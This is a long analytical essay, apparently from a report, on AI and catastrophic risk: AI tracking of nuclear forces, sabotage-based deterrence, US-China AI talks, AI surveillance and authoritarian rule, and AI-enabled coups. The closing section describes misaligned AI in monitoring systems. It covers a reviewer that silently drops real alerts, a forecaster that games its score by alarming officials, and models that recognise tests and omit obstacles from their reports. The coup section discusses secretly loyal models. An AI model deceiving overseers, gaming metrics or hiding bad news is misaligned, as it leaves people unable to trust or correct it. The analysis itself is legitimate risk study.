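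Lieber and Press thought sensors were eroding this protection as well. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, drones can stay over an area for many hours, and data reaches commanders much faster than it did during the Cold War. AI helps people find launchers in the resulting images. According to Long's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, machine learning already does much of the initial processing of satellite images at the American agency that analyses them, because there are far too many for people to handle. The US bases much of its targeting, both nuclear and conventional, on those images.

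Better sensors and software would still have to be extremely reliable to let an attacker destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces. If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, it has only a 54 per cent chance of destroying them all. With the same odds against each of 100 mobile launchers, it has about a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all, and five survive on average. An American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each, so missing just one submarine could mean losing dozens of cities. But Britain usually keeps only one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker who destroyed the others in port would have to find just one.

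A short head start makes a mobile launcher much harder to destroy. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys anything within 5 kilometres. Five minutes after the last sighting, one warhead can cover everywhere the launcher might be. After 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, the area is 36 times as large. If the missile arrived in ten minutes, the area would be only four times as large. Having to stay on roads reduces it further, because a heavy launcher can't drive through a forest. AI can shorten the delay between taking a picture and ordering an attack, but the missile's flight time stays the same, so to hit a moving launcher reliably, the attacker still needs weapons based nearby or warheads that can change their aim in flight.

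The sea is harder to search. Light and most radio waves hardly penetrate it, so navies rely mainly on sound. A day after the last contact, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres. If each underwater drone could hear it from 5 kilometres away, covering that area would take about 2,300 drones. Searching ten million square kilometres of ocean with no earlier contact would take about 127,000. The 5-kilometre range is an assumption, and real ranges vary widely with the submarine and the state of the sea. Still, the number of drones needed may explain why a navy would rather follow a submarine from its port than look for it in mid-ocean.

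AI can pick out faint engine noise that a human operator would miss, but it can't recover a sound that background noise has completely drowned out, and the newest submarines are very quiet. A submarine's owner can also escort it, jam the drones or send out decoys that imitate its noise. On land, an attacker facing 50 real launchers among 450 convincing decoys would have to destroy all 500 vehicles. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote a 2023 book on AI and nuclear deterrence, expects AI to be useful for this kind of deception. AI can generate false signals and learn what fools the enemy's software, so better AI on both sides might leave each less sure where the other's weapons are.

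Experts disagree about how this contest will end. In 2020 Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, even allowing for countermeasures. In a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were much more sceptical that AI would soon undermine nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would need near-perfect success in an operation it could never fully rehearse. The discussion that the Federation of American Scientists summarised in March 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because it covers the danger to a state's ability to retaliate but includes no estimate of how soon that danger might arise.

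The sceptics seem to be right about the large submarine fleets for now. Their case is weaker for a country such as North Korea, which has a small territory, a limited road network and a much stronger enemy with bases nearby. The Australian forecast also matters for decisions navies make today, because the United States expects its next missile submarines to serve into the 2080s. If tracking improves, the countries with the smallest arsenals will probably be the first to lose confidence that their weapons would survive an attack.

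### Belief can do the damage

A government can fear that its submarines are being tracked even when they are safe. A state that has learned to track submarines has good reason to keep this secret, because its rival would otherwise change its tactics or build quieter boats. The Soviet Union reportedly did this after John Walker, a spy in the American navy, revealed how easily the Americans could follow its submarines. So a government can't be reassured by a rival's silence, and a rival that hasn't made a breakthrough can't easily prove that it hasn't.

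The Soviet Union's fears in the early 1980s show how a government can mistake its worries for evidence. In an operation called RYAN, Soviet intelligence services told their officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack. According to an American intelligence review from 1990, a KGB computer model also measured Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Analysts regarded 60 or 70 per cent as safe, and by 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45. The model looked scientific, but it did not measure whether Washington intended to attack. Modern AI could estimate a rival's strength far more convincingly and still not show what the rival intends.

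Governments also fail to recognise capabilities that their rivals have. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes that American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about what had caused them. President Truman apparently still doubted long afterwards that the Soviets had the bomb. Software that analyses sonar recordings is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, so leaders could easily miss it or wrongly believe that a rival has it.

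False confidence may be the most dangerous error. A tracking system could work very well in exercises against a country's own submarines, whose noises its designers know, but badly against its rival's. The country might then act as if c1 were 30 when it was 90. Tests can't rule this out, because nobody can practise against an enemy's whole fleet in wartime.

### Preventing a rival's superintelligence

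Some leaders talk about AI itself as if whoever gets ahead will gain a lasting advantage. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". A rival that takes this literally has a motive to stop the leading project before it succeeds, even if the project has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might still find the rival's submarines, disable its missiles through cyberattacks, or invent a new kind of weapon.

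In March 2025 the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed basing a deterrence policy, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), on this motive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear state refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack the power supply openly, and finally bomb the data centres.

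Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that MAIM already described the position of the leading states, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They wanted governments to make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and giving rivals enough information to keep them from panicking. The policy would also restrain a state that might lose control of its own AI, since its rivals would have as much reason to prevent an accident as to prevent a conquest.

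The first-strike rule helps show how this differs from nuclear deterrence. Let c be the loss from sabotage, including any retaliation, q the chance that it works, c2 the loss from letting a dangerous rival project succeed, and p the chance that the project is dangerous. Sabotage looks worthwhile when p × q × c2 is greater than c, which means p must exceed c / (q × c2). If c2 is again 100, a covert cyberattack with a loss of 5 and a 50 per cent chance of working looks worthwhile once p exceeds 10 per cent. For bombing, with a loss of 50 and an 80 per cent chance of working, p must exceed 62.5 per cent.

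The numbers are invented, but covert sabotage is clearly much less damaging than nuclear war, so states would probably try it on much weaker evidence. Nuclear deterrence succeeds if nobody ever attacks, but MAIM could involve regular attacks on rival projects, each giving the victim a reason to retaliate. A nuclear state can also retaliate after an attack, whereas a state relying on MAIM has to recognise the dangerous project and stop it before it succeeds. This makes MAIM closer to preventive war than to mutual assured destruction.

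Critics have focused on whether states could recognise the danger in time. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, partly because governments can't see rivals' work clearly enough or be confident that an attack would stop it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted clearer limits that would apply much earlier in development. States that wait until a project is close to superintelligence may have hardly any time to act.

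It would be hard to agree on such a limit. Nuclear inspectors can say roughly how much plutonium or enriched uranium is a cause for concern, because physics determines how much a bomb needs. Panda points out in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists that no comparable quantity exists for computing power, since data, training methods and system design matter too. He also doubts that AI will necessarily have a "Hiroshima moment". It may spread gradually, as electricity did, while armies and companies spend years learning how to use it. That would make a sudden decisive advantage less likely but would also leave governments arguing about when to act.

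Sabotage may delay a rival's programme only briefly, even when it destroys its target. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, to prevent Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a much more determined secret weapons programme. A government that lost a data centre to sabotage might likewise spread its chips among many smaller sites or put them underground. Its rivals would then know less about its progress and have more reason to fear it.

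In a reply to critics later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence was still the best available option. They have a point, since states can try sabotage with or without a published theory, and clear limits would be better than unspoken ones. But the strongest parts of the proposal are the limits, the information and the inspections, and states could adopt these without threatening to bomb anyone. Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, now worries openly about control as well as competition. In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a vastly smarter superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

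### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A state with no intention of sabotaging anyone might still appear to have done so. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. Under the first-strike rule, a phone call that convinced the other state of this would lower p.

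The two governments have started to set up a way to make that call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led their teams in a first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents' summit in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The Chinese foreign ministry then said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold another dialogue in November. The White House described the outcome in similar terms.

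Bessent explained the purpose more fully in a November speech, before the presidents met again. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports him saying that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Straits Times quotes the same testing plan.

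The channel still has important gaps. In comments reported by The Straits Times, Stephen Wu, an investment manager, asked whether the agreement defines an incident and who will answer at each end. A stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash might each call for a different official. The governments also have to keep the line open when relations are bad. Citing the South China Morning Post, UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the governments agreed to restore it, but they used it little.

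Military officials are working separately on crisis communication. A new working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, after the two governments agreed to speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. According to UA.News, the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. The memorandum might eventually do more for nuclear stability than the AI channel, because a commander who has lost contact with a submarine needs to speak to another commander, and the AI channel currently runs through treasury and trade officials.

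On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI "under human control", without mentioning military operations.

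VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their opponents.

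None of these agreements would reduce the fear of a disarming attack very much. An AI that tracks submarines does not decide whether to launch weapons, so a state could develop one without violating the Shenzhen understanding. A human would still give the order, but with better information about where to aim. To raise c1 again, states would need quieter submarines, more decoys or limits on tracking. During the Cold War, some arms control specialists proposed areas of sea where neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. The superpowers never adopted the idea, partly because the submarines that hunt missile submarines also protect ships and coasts.

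Competition over AI continues alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said America had to stay ahead. Frudd notes that the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about Trump's confidence, the talks may become harder to sustain if China starts to catch up.

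The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November 2026, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. The dialogue would give them a chance to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the phone when one occurs.

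## How AI surveillance can entrench authoritarian rule

An AI can be perfectly aligned with a ruler, with no aims of its own, and help him stay in power for life by reading every message he tells it to read. This is misuse rather than misalignment, so keeping AI under human control, as Trump and Xi agreed to do in Shenzhen, doesn't protect citizens from whoever controls it. Progress on alignment could even make this misuse easier, because a ruler wants an AI that does exactly what he intends.

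In a 2008 book chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan studied how long such a regime could last. Governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but Caplan thinks they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler who wanted only to keep his position could be much less violent, especially if he knew exactly whom to arrest.

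### Finding opponents

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people. China would need nearly 8 million full-time staff to match that ratio of about one for every 180 people. Even with that many people, the Stasi couldn't follow most of what East Germans wrote and said.

Language models remove much of this limit. Suppose every East German spoke or wrote 15,000 words a day and the Stasi could record every word. Some cheap models in 2025 could process about 750,000 words for ten cents, so processing everything would cost about $12 million a year. Collecting the words would cost far more, although most people now carry a phone that already records some of what they say or write.

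Software that is nearly useless against rare catastrophic attacks can also be good enough for repression. Opponents of a government are much easier to find than people plotting to destroy civilisation, because there are many more of them. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged by the very accurate detector described earlier was a plotter. If one person in 20 opposes the government, and much less accurate software catches 80 per cent of these opponents while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of everyone else, nearly half the people it flags are real opponents. A ruler who controls the courts can tolerate the false alarms. He can also tolerate missing a fifth of his opponents, since a few scattered dissidents can't bring him down, whereas one missed plotter with a virus might kill millions.

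Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have already used lists like this. According to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, about 64 per cent, to "education and training" camps and put another 706 in criminal detention.

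More recent cases are less well documented but support the same conclusion. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones, facial recognition and a phone app called Nazer to find women who broke its headscarf law. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted ChatGPT's help with a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs. It is not publicly known whether anyone built the system.

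Better identification of opponents may also change how a ruler treats everybody else. The political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems. Local governments with the systems spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler has to keep all his subjects fairly content when he doesn't know which of them are enemies, but may arrest the enemies and spend less on everyone else once he can identify them. This removes one of the usual reasons for a dictatorship to make concessions. Cutting services could backfire, though, if people who lose their clinics and schools become opponents.

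### Stopping a crowd before it forms

Even a widely hated government can survive if its opponents never act together. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the police arrest only the person who needs five others before the riot begins, it stops at five people. If they instead arrest ten people at random beforehand, it stops at about eight on average.

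Real crowds are harder to stop, because several people may be ready to join at each stage. But the example explains why a government may care more about organisers than about critics. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors left up a lot of harsh criticism of the government but deleted posts that might lead to collective action, including posts that supported the government.

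*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI itself suppresses unrest. It matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of facial-recognition AI purchases by local police and other security agencies. When an area had about 18 more of these events than usual in a quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter.

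It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because agencies buy more AI where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make the AI look as if it caused unrest. The researchers therefore used local weather, such as thunder, which helps predict whether people will join in when others are protesting elsewhere in China. Where security agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had bought more AI together with high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone didn't suppress unrest, which suggests that recognising people matters more than recording them.

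The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were a choice, so areas that bought a lot of AI may have differed in other ways. To check for this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found that it had no clear effect on unrest. They don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

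Local unrest is also much smaller in scale than revolution. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Surveillance cameras didn't deter them, and within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions. Police then traced some of the protesters, partly through their phones, and detained them. Surveillance may be more effective at stopping a sudden protest from becoming a lasting movement than at preventing it in the first place.

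### Staying quiet

If surveillance makes people censor themselves, a government doesn't need to arrest them to silence them. The legal scholar Jon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on how he measured them, although reading the articles was legal.

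If people hide their opinions in the same way, opponents of a government can't tell how many others agree with them. In Granovetter's model, where people join a crowd only after enough others have, everyone would then wait for others to act first. However, Penney's evidence concerns an English-language encyclopedia and surveillance by a democratic government. People in a dictatorship may have stopped reading about sensitive topics long ago, so extra surveillance might change their behaviour less.

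Democracies have begun to use AI in ways that could discourage people from speaking out. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to help find foreign students whose social media posts appeared to support Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. Foreign academics later testified in court that the government's arrests of pro-Palestinian students and scholars had made them avoid protests and keep their opinions to themselves. They didn't testify about the software, so their testimony can't show how much the AI contributed. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech.

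Hungary's threat to use facial recognition failed to keep people away from the 2025 Budapest Pride march. In March, parliament banned the march and allowed police to use the technology to identify and fine anyone who attended. At least 100,000 people marched that June, according to the organisers, making it the city's largest Pride march yet. The police later announced that they would not fine the participants. A government that still has to face elections and European courts would find it hard to punish 100,000 people, even if software could easily identify them.

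### Soldiers who can refuse

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The government had assembled thousands of police and soldiers, and many marchers expected a massacre, but the forces held back. In August 1991, during an attempted coup in Moscow, officers of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament. In both cases, the leaders had plenty of information about their opponents but not enough people willing to shoot them.

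"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for human officials and soldiers to cooperate in a coup (discussed in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey him alone. An insider at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty. It would hide this loyalty while armies and ministries adopted the model, and might build the same loyalty into successors it helped to develop. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

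None of these routes requires an AI with aims of its own. A secretly loyal model would look misaligned to the army that bought it, but it would be serving whoever planted the loyalty.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 36 per cent, and an organiser who fears a refusal may never give the order. If 20 copies of one obedient model command the units, they will all obey. A model trained to refuse illegal orders would make the coup much harder, since all the copies would refuse. But whoever controls the model's training could remove the refusal.

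The evidence that AI is replacing the people who carry out repression is still modest. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that a larger share of the new officers worked at desks. Desk officers can still refuse orders, and no army can yet hold a hostile city with machines alone.

For now, AI companies can refuse as well. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Such refusals help, but a determined government can look for another AI supplier more easily than it can replace its army.

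If AI also did most of the work in the economy, a general strike would put much less pressure on a ruler. Rulers funded by oil already depend less on taxpayers than others do, and a ruler who owned an AI workforce could depend on them even less. But he would depend heavily on the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempted an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because no human forces would be left to control them.

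### Choosing an heir

Even a ruler who is never overthrown by his subjects or his generals eventually dies. In extracts from his chapter published by Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao's. He concludes that succession is the key to a totalitarian regime's survival. The founder has to find an equally ruthless successor, who then has to find another.

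Contact with freer countries makes it harder for a regime to keep its future leaders committed. To keep up with those countries, it has to let some of these future leaders learn what they know, and they may notice that people there live better. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* wondered why Stalin's successors lost their nerve, and suspected that they had noticed Western prosperity. Caplan therefore most fears movement towards a world government and technology that solves the problem of succession.

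AI could help with succession by checking the loyalty of candidates. A dictator choosing an heir today has to rely on reports from people who want the job themselves. Software could read 30 years of a candidate's messages and compare what he told his wife with what he said in meetings. It might have exposed a reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev before he reached the top, though a careful candidate who knew about the software would watch his words at home too. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, drawing on Caplan, adds that longer-lived leaders could make a regime more stable. If AI greatly extended human life, succession would come up much less often.

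Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman went further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by considering an institution that needs no human heir. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do any intellectual work that people do. A ruler could store detailed copies of his goals in many places, so that if one copy changed, it could be corrected to match the majority. AGI systems would interpret the goals when something unforeseen happened. To keep their own values from drifting, they could restart from an earlier version or consult a simulation of the ruler's mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that an institution with these systems and no serious rivals could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

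Their argument is about what would be possible, not what is likely. The regime would need AI far more capable than a face-recognition system, enough power to defeat all opposition, and a solution to the alignment problem, since otherwise the AI systems might pursue something the ruler never wanted. If those conditions held, the lack of a suitable heir would no longer limit how long the regime lasted.

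### How long could it last?

To be permanent, a regime has to remove nearly every cause of its collapse. Suppose a dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling because its elite turns on it, and a 0.5 per cent chance each of falling to a popular revolt, a failed succession or outside pressure, for a total of 2.5 per cent a year. The table shows how long the regime has an even chance of lasting as its rulers remove these causes.

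| Causes that remain | Yearly chance of falling | Even chance of lasting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 2.5% | 27 years |
| All except revolt | 2% | 34 years |
| Succession and outside pressure | 1% | 69 years |
| Outside pressure only | 0.5% | 138 years |
| A tenth of the outside pressure | 0.05% | about 1,400 years |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how much harder it is to achieve lock-in than to prolong a dictatorship. In this example, perfect surveillance of ordinary citizens would add only seven years. Even if three of the four causes were removed completely, the regime would probably fall within 150 years. Removing one cause may also reduce the others, since a revolt, for example, is much more dangerous if part of the elite joins it.

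Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes), he admits that this is one of the weakest parts of his wider argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* defends the idea more carefully, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

Past regimes offer little evidence that totalitarian rule could be permanent. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, notes that no totalitarian state has come close to the world dominance it would probably need to last permanently. The Stasi was one of the most thorough surveillance organisations in history, yet the Berlin Wall opened a month after the Leipzig march. Stasi officers knew a lot about public discontent, but they couldn't repair the economy or persuade the Soviet Union to send troops.

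### Which checks AI would weaken

Dictators have usually been in more danger from their colleagues than from the public. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or about 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratise 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. Another dictator often took over afterwards, so these figures are better evidence of how long leaders last than of how long regimes do.

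AI could help a ruler watch his generals as well as his citizens, but whoever runs the system then becomes a greater threat to him than any general. Vladimir Kryuchkov, for example, was head of the KGB when he helped lead the 1991 coup against Gorbachev. A ruler could reduce this danger by having the AI report only to him, if he understood it well enough to know that nobody had altered it. Few presidents could check this for themselves, so they would have to trust an engineer instead of a spy chief. Competition within the elite would probably survive present-day AI surveillance, but it might not survive a highly capable AI that was demonstrably loyal to one person.

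Critics also point out that a well-informed government can still be incompetent. Frightened people tell the ruler what he wants to hear, and AI trained on what they write could repeat their lies. Camera footage, phone locations and purchase records are harder to fake, so a ruler might learn that shops were empty even if every official denied it. But he would still have to change the policy responsible, which he may have invented himself. Advanced AI could find a better policy but couldn't make him adopt it, and an obedient AI would carry out a terrible plan as faithfully as a good one. The ruler's bad judgment may remain one of the stronger checks on his power for as long as he makes the important decisions.

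Incompetence is less likely to bring down a regime if nobody can take advantage of it. North Korea's economy has performed dreadfully for decades, yet the Kim family remains in power. A country that falls far behind its rivals may lose a war, or its elite may lose faith in the regime, but a world government would have no rivals.

Outside pressure on authoritarian governments has often relied on freer countries being richer and more inventive, and AI surveillance may reduce that advantage. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese AI firms that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in this case seems to have helped a modern industry, which weakens the hope that a government must choose between controlling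 its people and developing advanced technology. The finding doesn't show that dictatorships can match democracies generally, because it covers only one industry, for which the police are an unusually good customer.

Having several independent states would still be the best protection against permanent tyranny, because they can compete with a tyranny, shelter its exiles and show its officials another way to live. The danger would be greatest if one country gained a large and lasting lead in AI, because it could use that lead to dominate the others, leaving no outside state strong enough to put pressure on it.

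### Tyranny and catastrophe

A permanent tyranny might never meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, since it could take power without mass killing or economic collapse. It could still be an existential catastrophe, because people would be permanently unable to correct their rulers' mistakes, including moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. By contrast, a pandemic that killed a fifth of the population would be terrible, but civilisation could recover over the following centuries.

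Estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism vary widely. According to Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%". Caplan's guess predates modern AI, and neither figure comes from a model that anyone could check.

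Caplan's estimate of the risk of lasting global totalitarianism, spread evenly over time, would be 0.5 per cent a century, far below the 1 in 30 that Ord gives for engineered pandemics over the present century. That gap alone doesn't justify surveillance, because its value depends on how much it would change each risk. Suppose worldwide monitoring raised the chance of permanent tyranny by one percentage point over the century, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The monitoring would then have to prevent at least 30 per cent of the catastrophic pandemics to be worthwhile. If life under the tyranny were worth half as much as a free future, it would have to prevent at least 15 per cent.

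The monitoring could easily fall short, and a surveillance system may become useful to a tyrant long before it offers much protection from a virus. It should also be credited only with protection that other measures couldn't provide. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* thinks vaccines and protective equipment could be enough without mass surveillance. If those measures stopped half of the pandemics, monitoring would have to stop 60 per cent of the rest to justify the same extra risk of tyranny.

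If Bostrom is right that there will be no defence against some technologies, preventing even one disaster caused by them could be worth a substantial risk of tyranny. But he thinks this would require worldwide enforcement, which is the step towards world government that Caplan fears most. Caplan argued in 2008 that turning to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could lead to a greater threat.

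A tyranny also doesn't have to be permanent to matter. The 100 million civilian deaths that Caplan attributes to brutal governments are about a twelfth of the number in Bostrom's threshold. They all happened in a single century, when rulers had to rely on people to do most of their surveillance.

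## What a misaligned AI could do inside monitoring and crisis systems

A ruler who replaces his informants and officers with AI has to trust that it really obeys him. A health ministry or an air force that gives AI the same kind of work faces the same problem, even if everyone in charge means well. The damage a misaligned AI can do depends largely on where people use it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares a military AI that transcribes old documents with one in a targeting system, where a failure could kill people within minutes.

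Monitoring and crisis systems are among the worst places to have a misaligned AI. The people responsible for correcting it rely largely on its summaries to know what is happening, and it can act before they have checked its reasons. They depend on it most during an emergency, so they will be reluctant to switch it off when a fault would do the most harm.

### A threat that nobody reports

Suppose an AI reviews the alerts from a thousand sewage laboratories and decides which ones a person will see. In training, its developers rewarded it whenever human reviewers judged an alert worth their time. They wanted it to find dangerous viruses, but it may have learned to avoid annoying the reviewers. The two aims usually lead to the same behaviour. They conflict when an alert is real but hard to prove, because reviewers might complain if the AI forwards it, and the AI receives no penalty for dropping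 it.

If the AI reviewer had missed the virus by mistake, the evidence would look different. Mistakes tend to cluster where the data is poor, and the software would probably miss similar sequences in a test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates dangers that come from a model's incompetence from those that come from its competence. The misaligned reviewer belongs in the second group because it can recognise the virus and still drop the alert. If a minister had ordered the alert suppressed, investigators might find the instruction or an official who remembered it. With a misaligned reviewer, they may find neither a lack of skill nor a person responsible.

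Randomly checking the alerts that the AI dismisses helps only if experts check a lot of them. If one in every thousand dismissed alerts is a real threat, an expert who re-examines 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one, and would have to re-examine about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Planting fake threats among the alerts takes less work, but it works only if the AI can't recognise them.

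Models seem to be getting better at noticing tests. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 report on those models, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Leaving a software problem out of a progress report is very different from concealing a pandemic, but the same habit would be dangerous in a system whose job is to report bad news.

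### A false picture of a crisis

An AI that developers want to forecast crises accurately could learn to improve its score by making events more predictable, even if that makes a crisis worse. Suppose a government scores its AI analyst by ForecastBench's rule, under which lower scores are better. If a border clash has a 50 per cent chance of happening and the AI forecasts 50 per cent, its expected score is 0.25. If its briefings frighten ministers into moving troops and the clash becomes 90 per cent likely, it can forecast 90 per cent and expect a score of 0.09. It could expect the same score if it calmed things down until the chance was 10 per cent, but alarming people may be easier.

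In Petrov's case, the ground radars didn't confirm the satellites' alarm. An AI that summarised both sources could hide such a disagreement, or invent a plausible reason for it. Ministers who tend to trust a machine's advice may not discover this in time.

A general who wanted a war could get the same briefing from a perfectly obedient AI. Anthropic (2026), which ran simulations with models from six developers, calls this "harmful compliance" and distinguishes it from "agentic misalignment". Dismissing the general would stop the harmful compliance, but it wouldn't stop a misaligned AI that gained from alarming people.

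An AI has already put false information into a police system, though it had no consequences. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out made-up tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not filling in forms.

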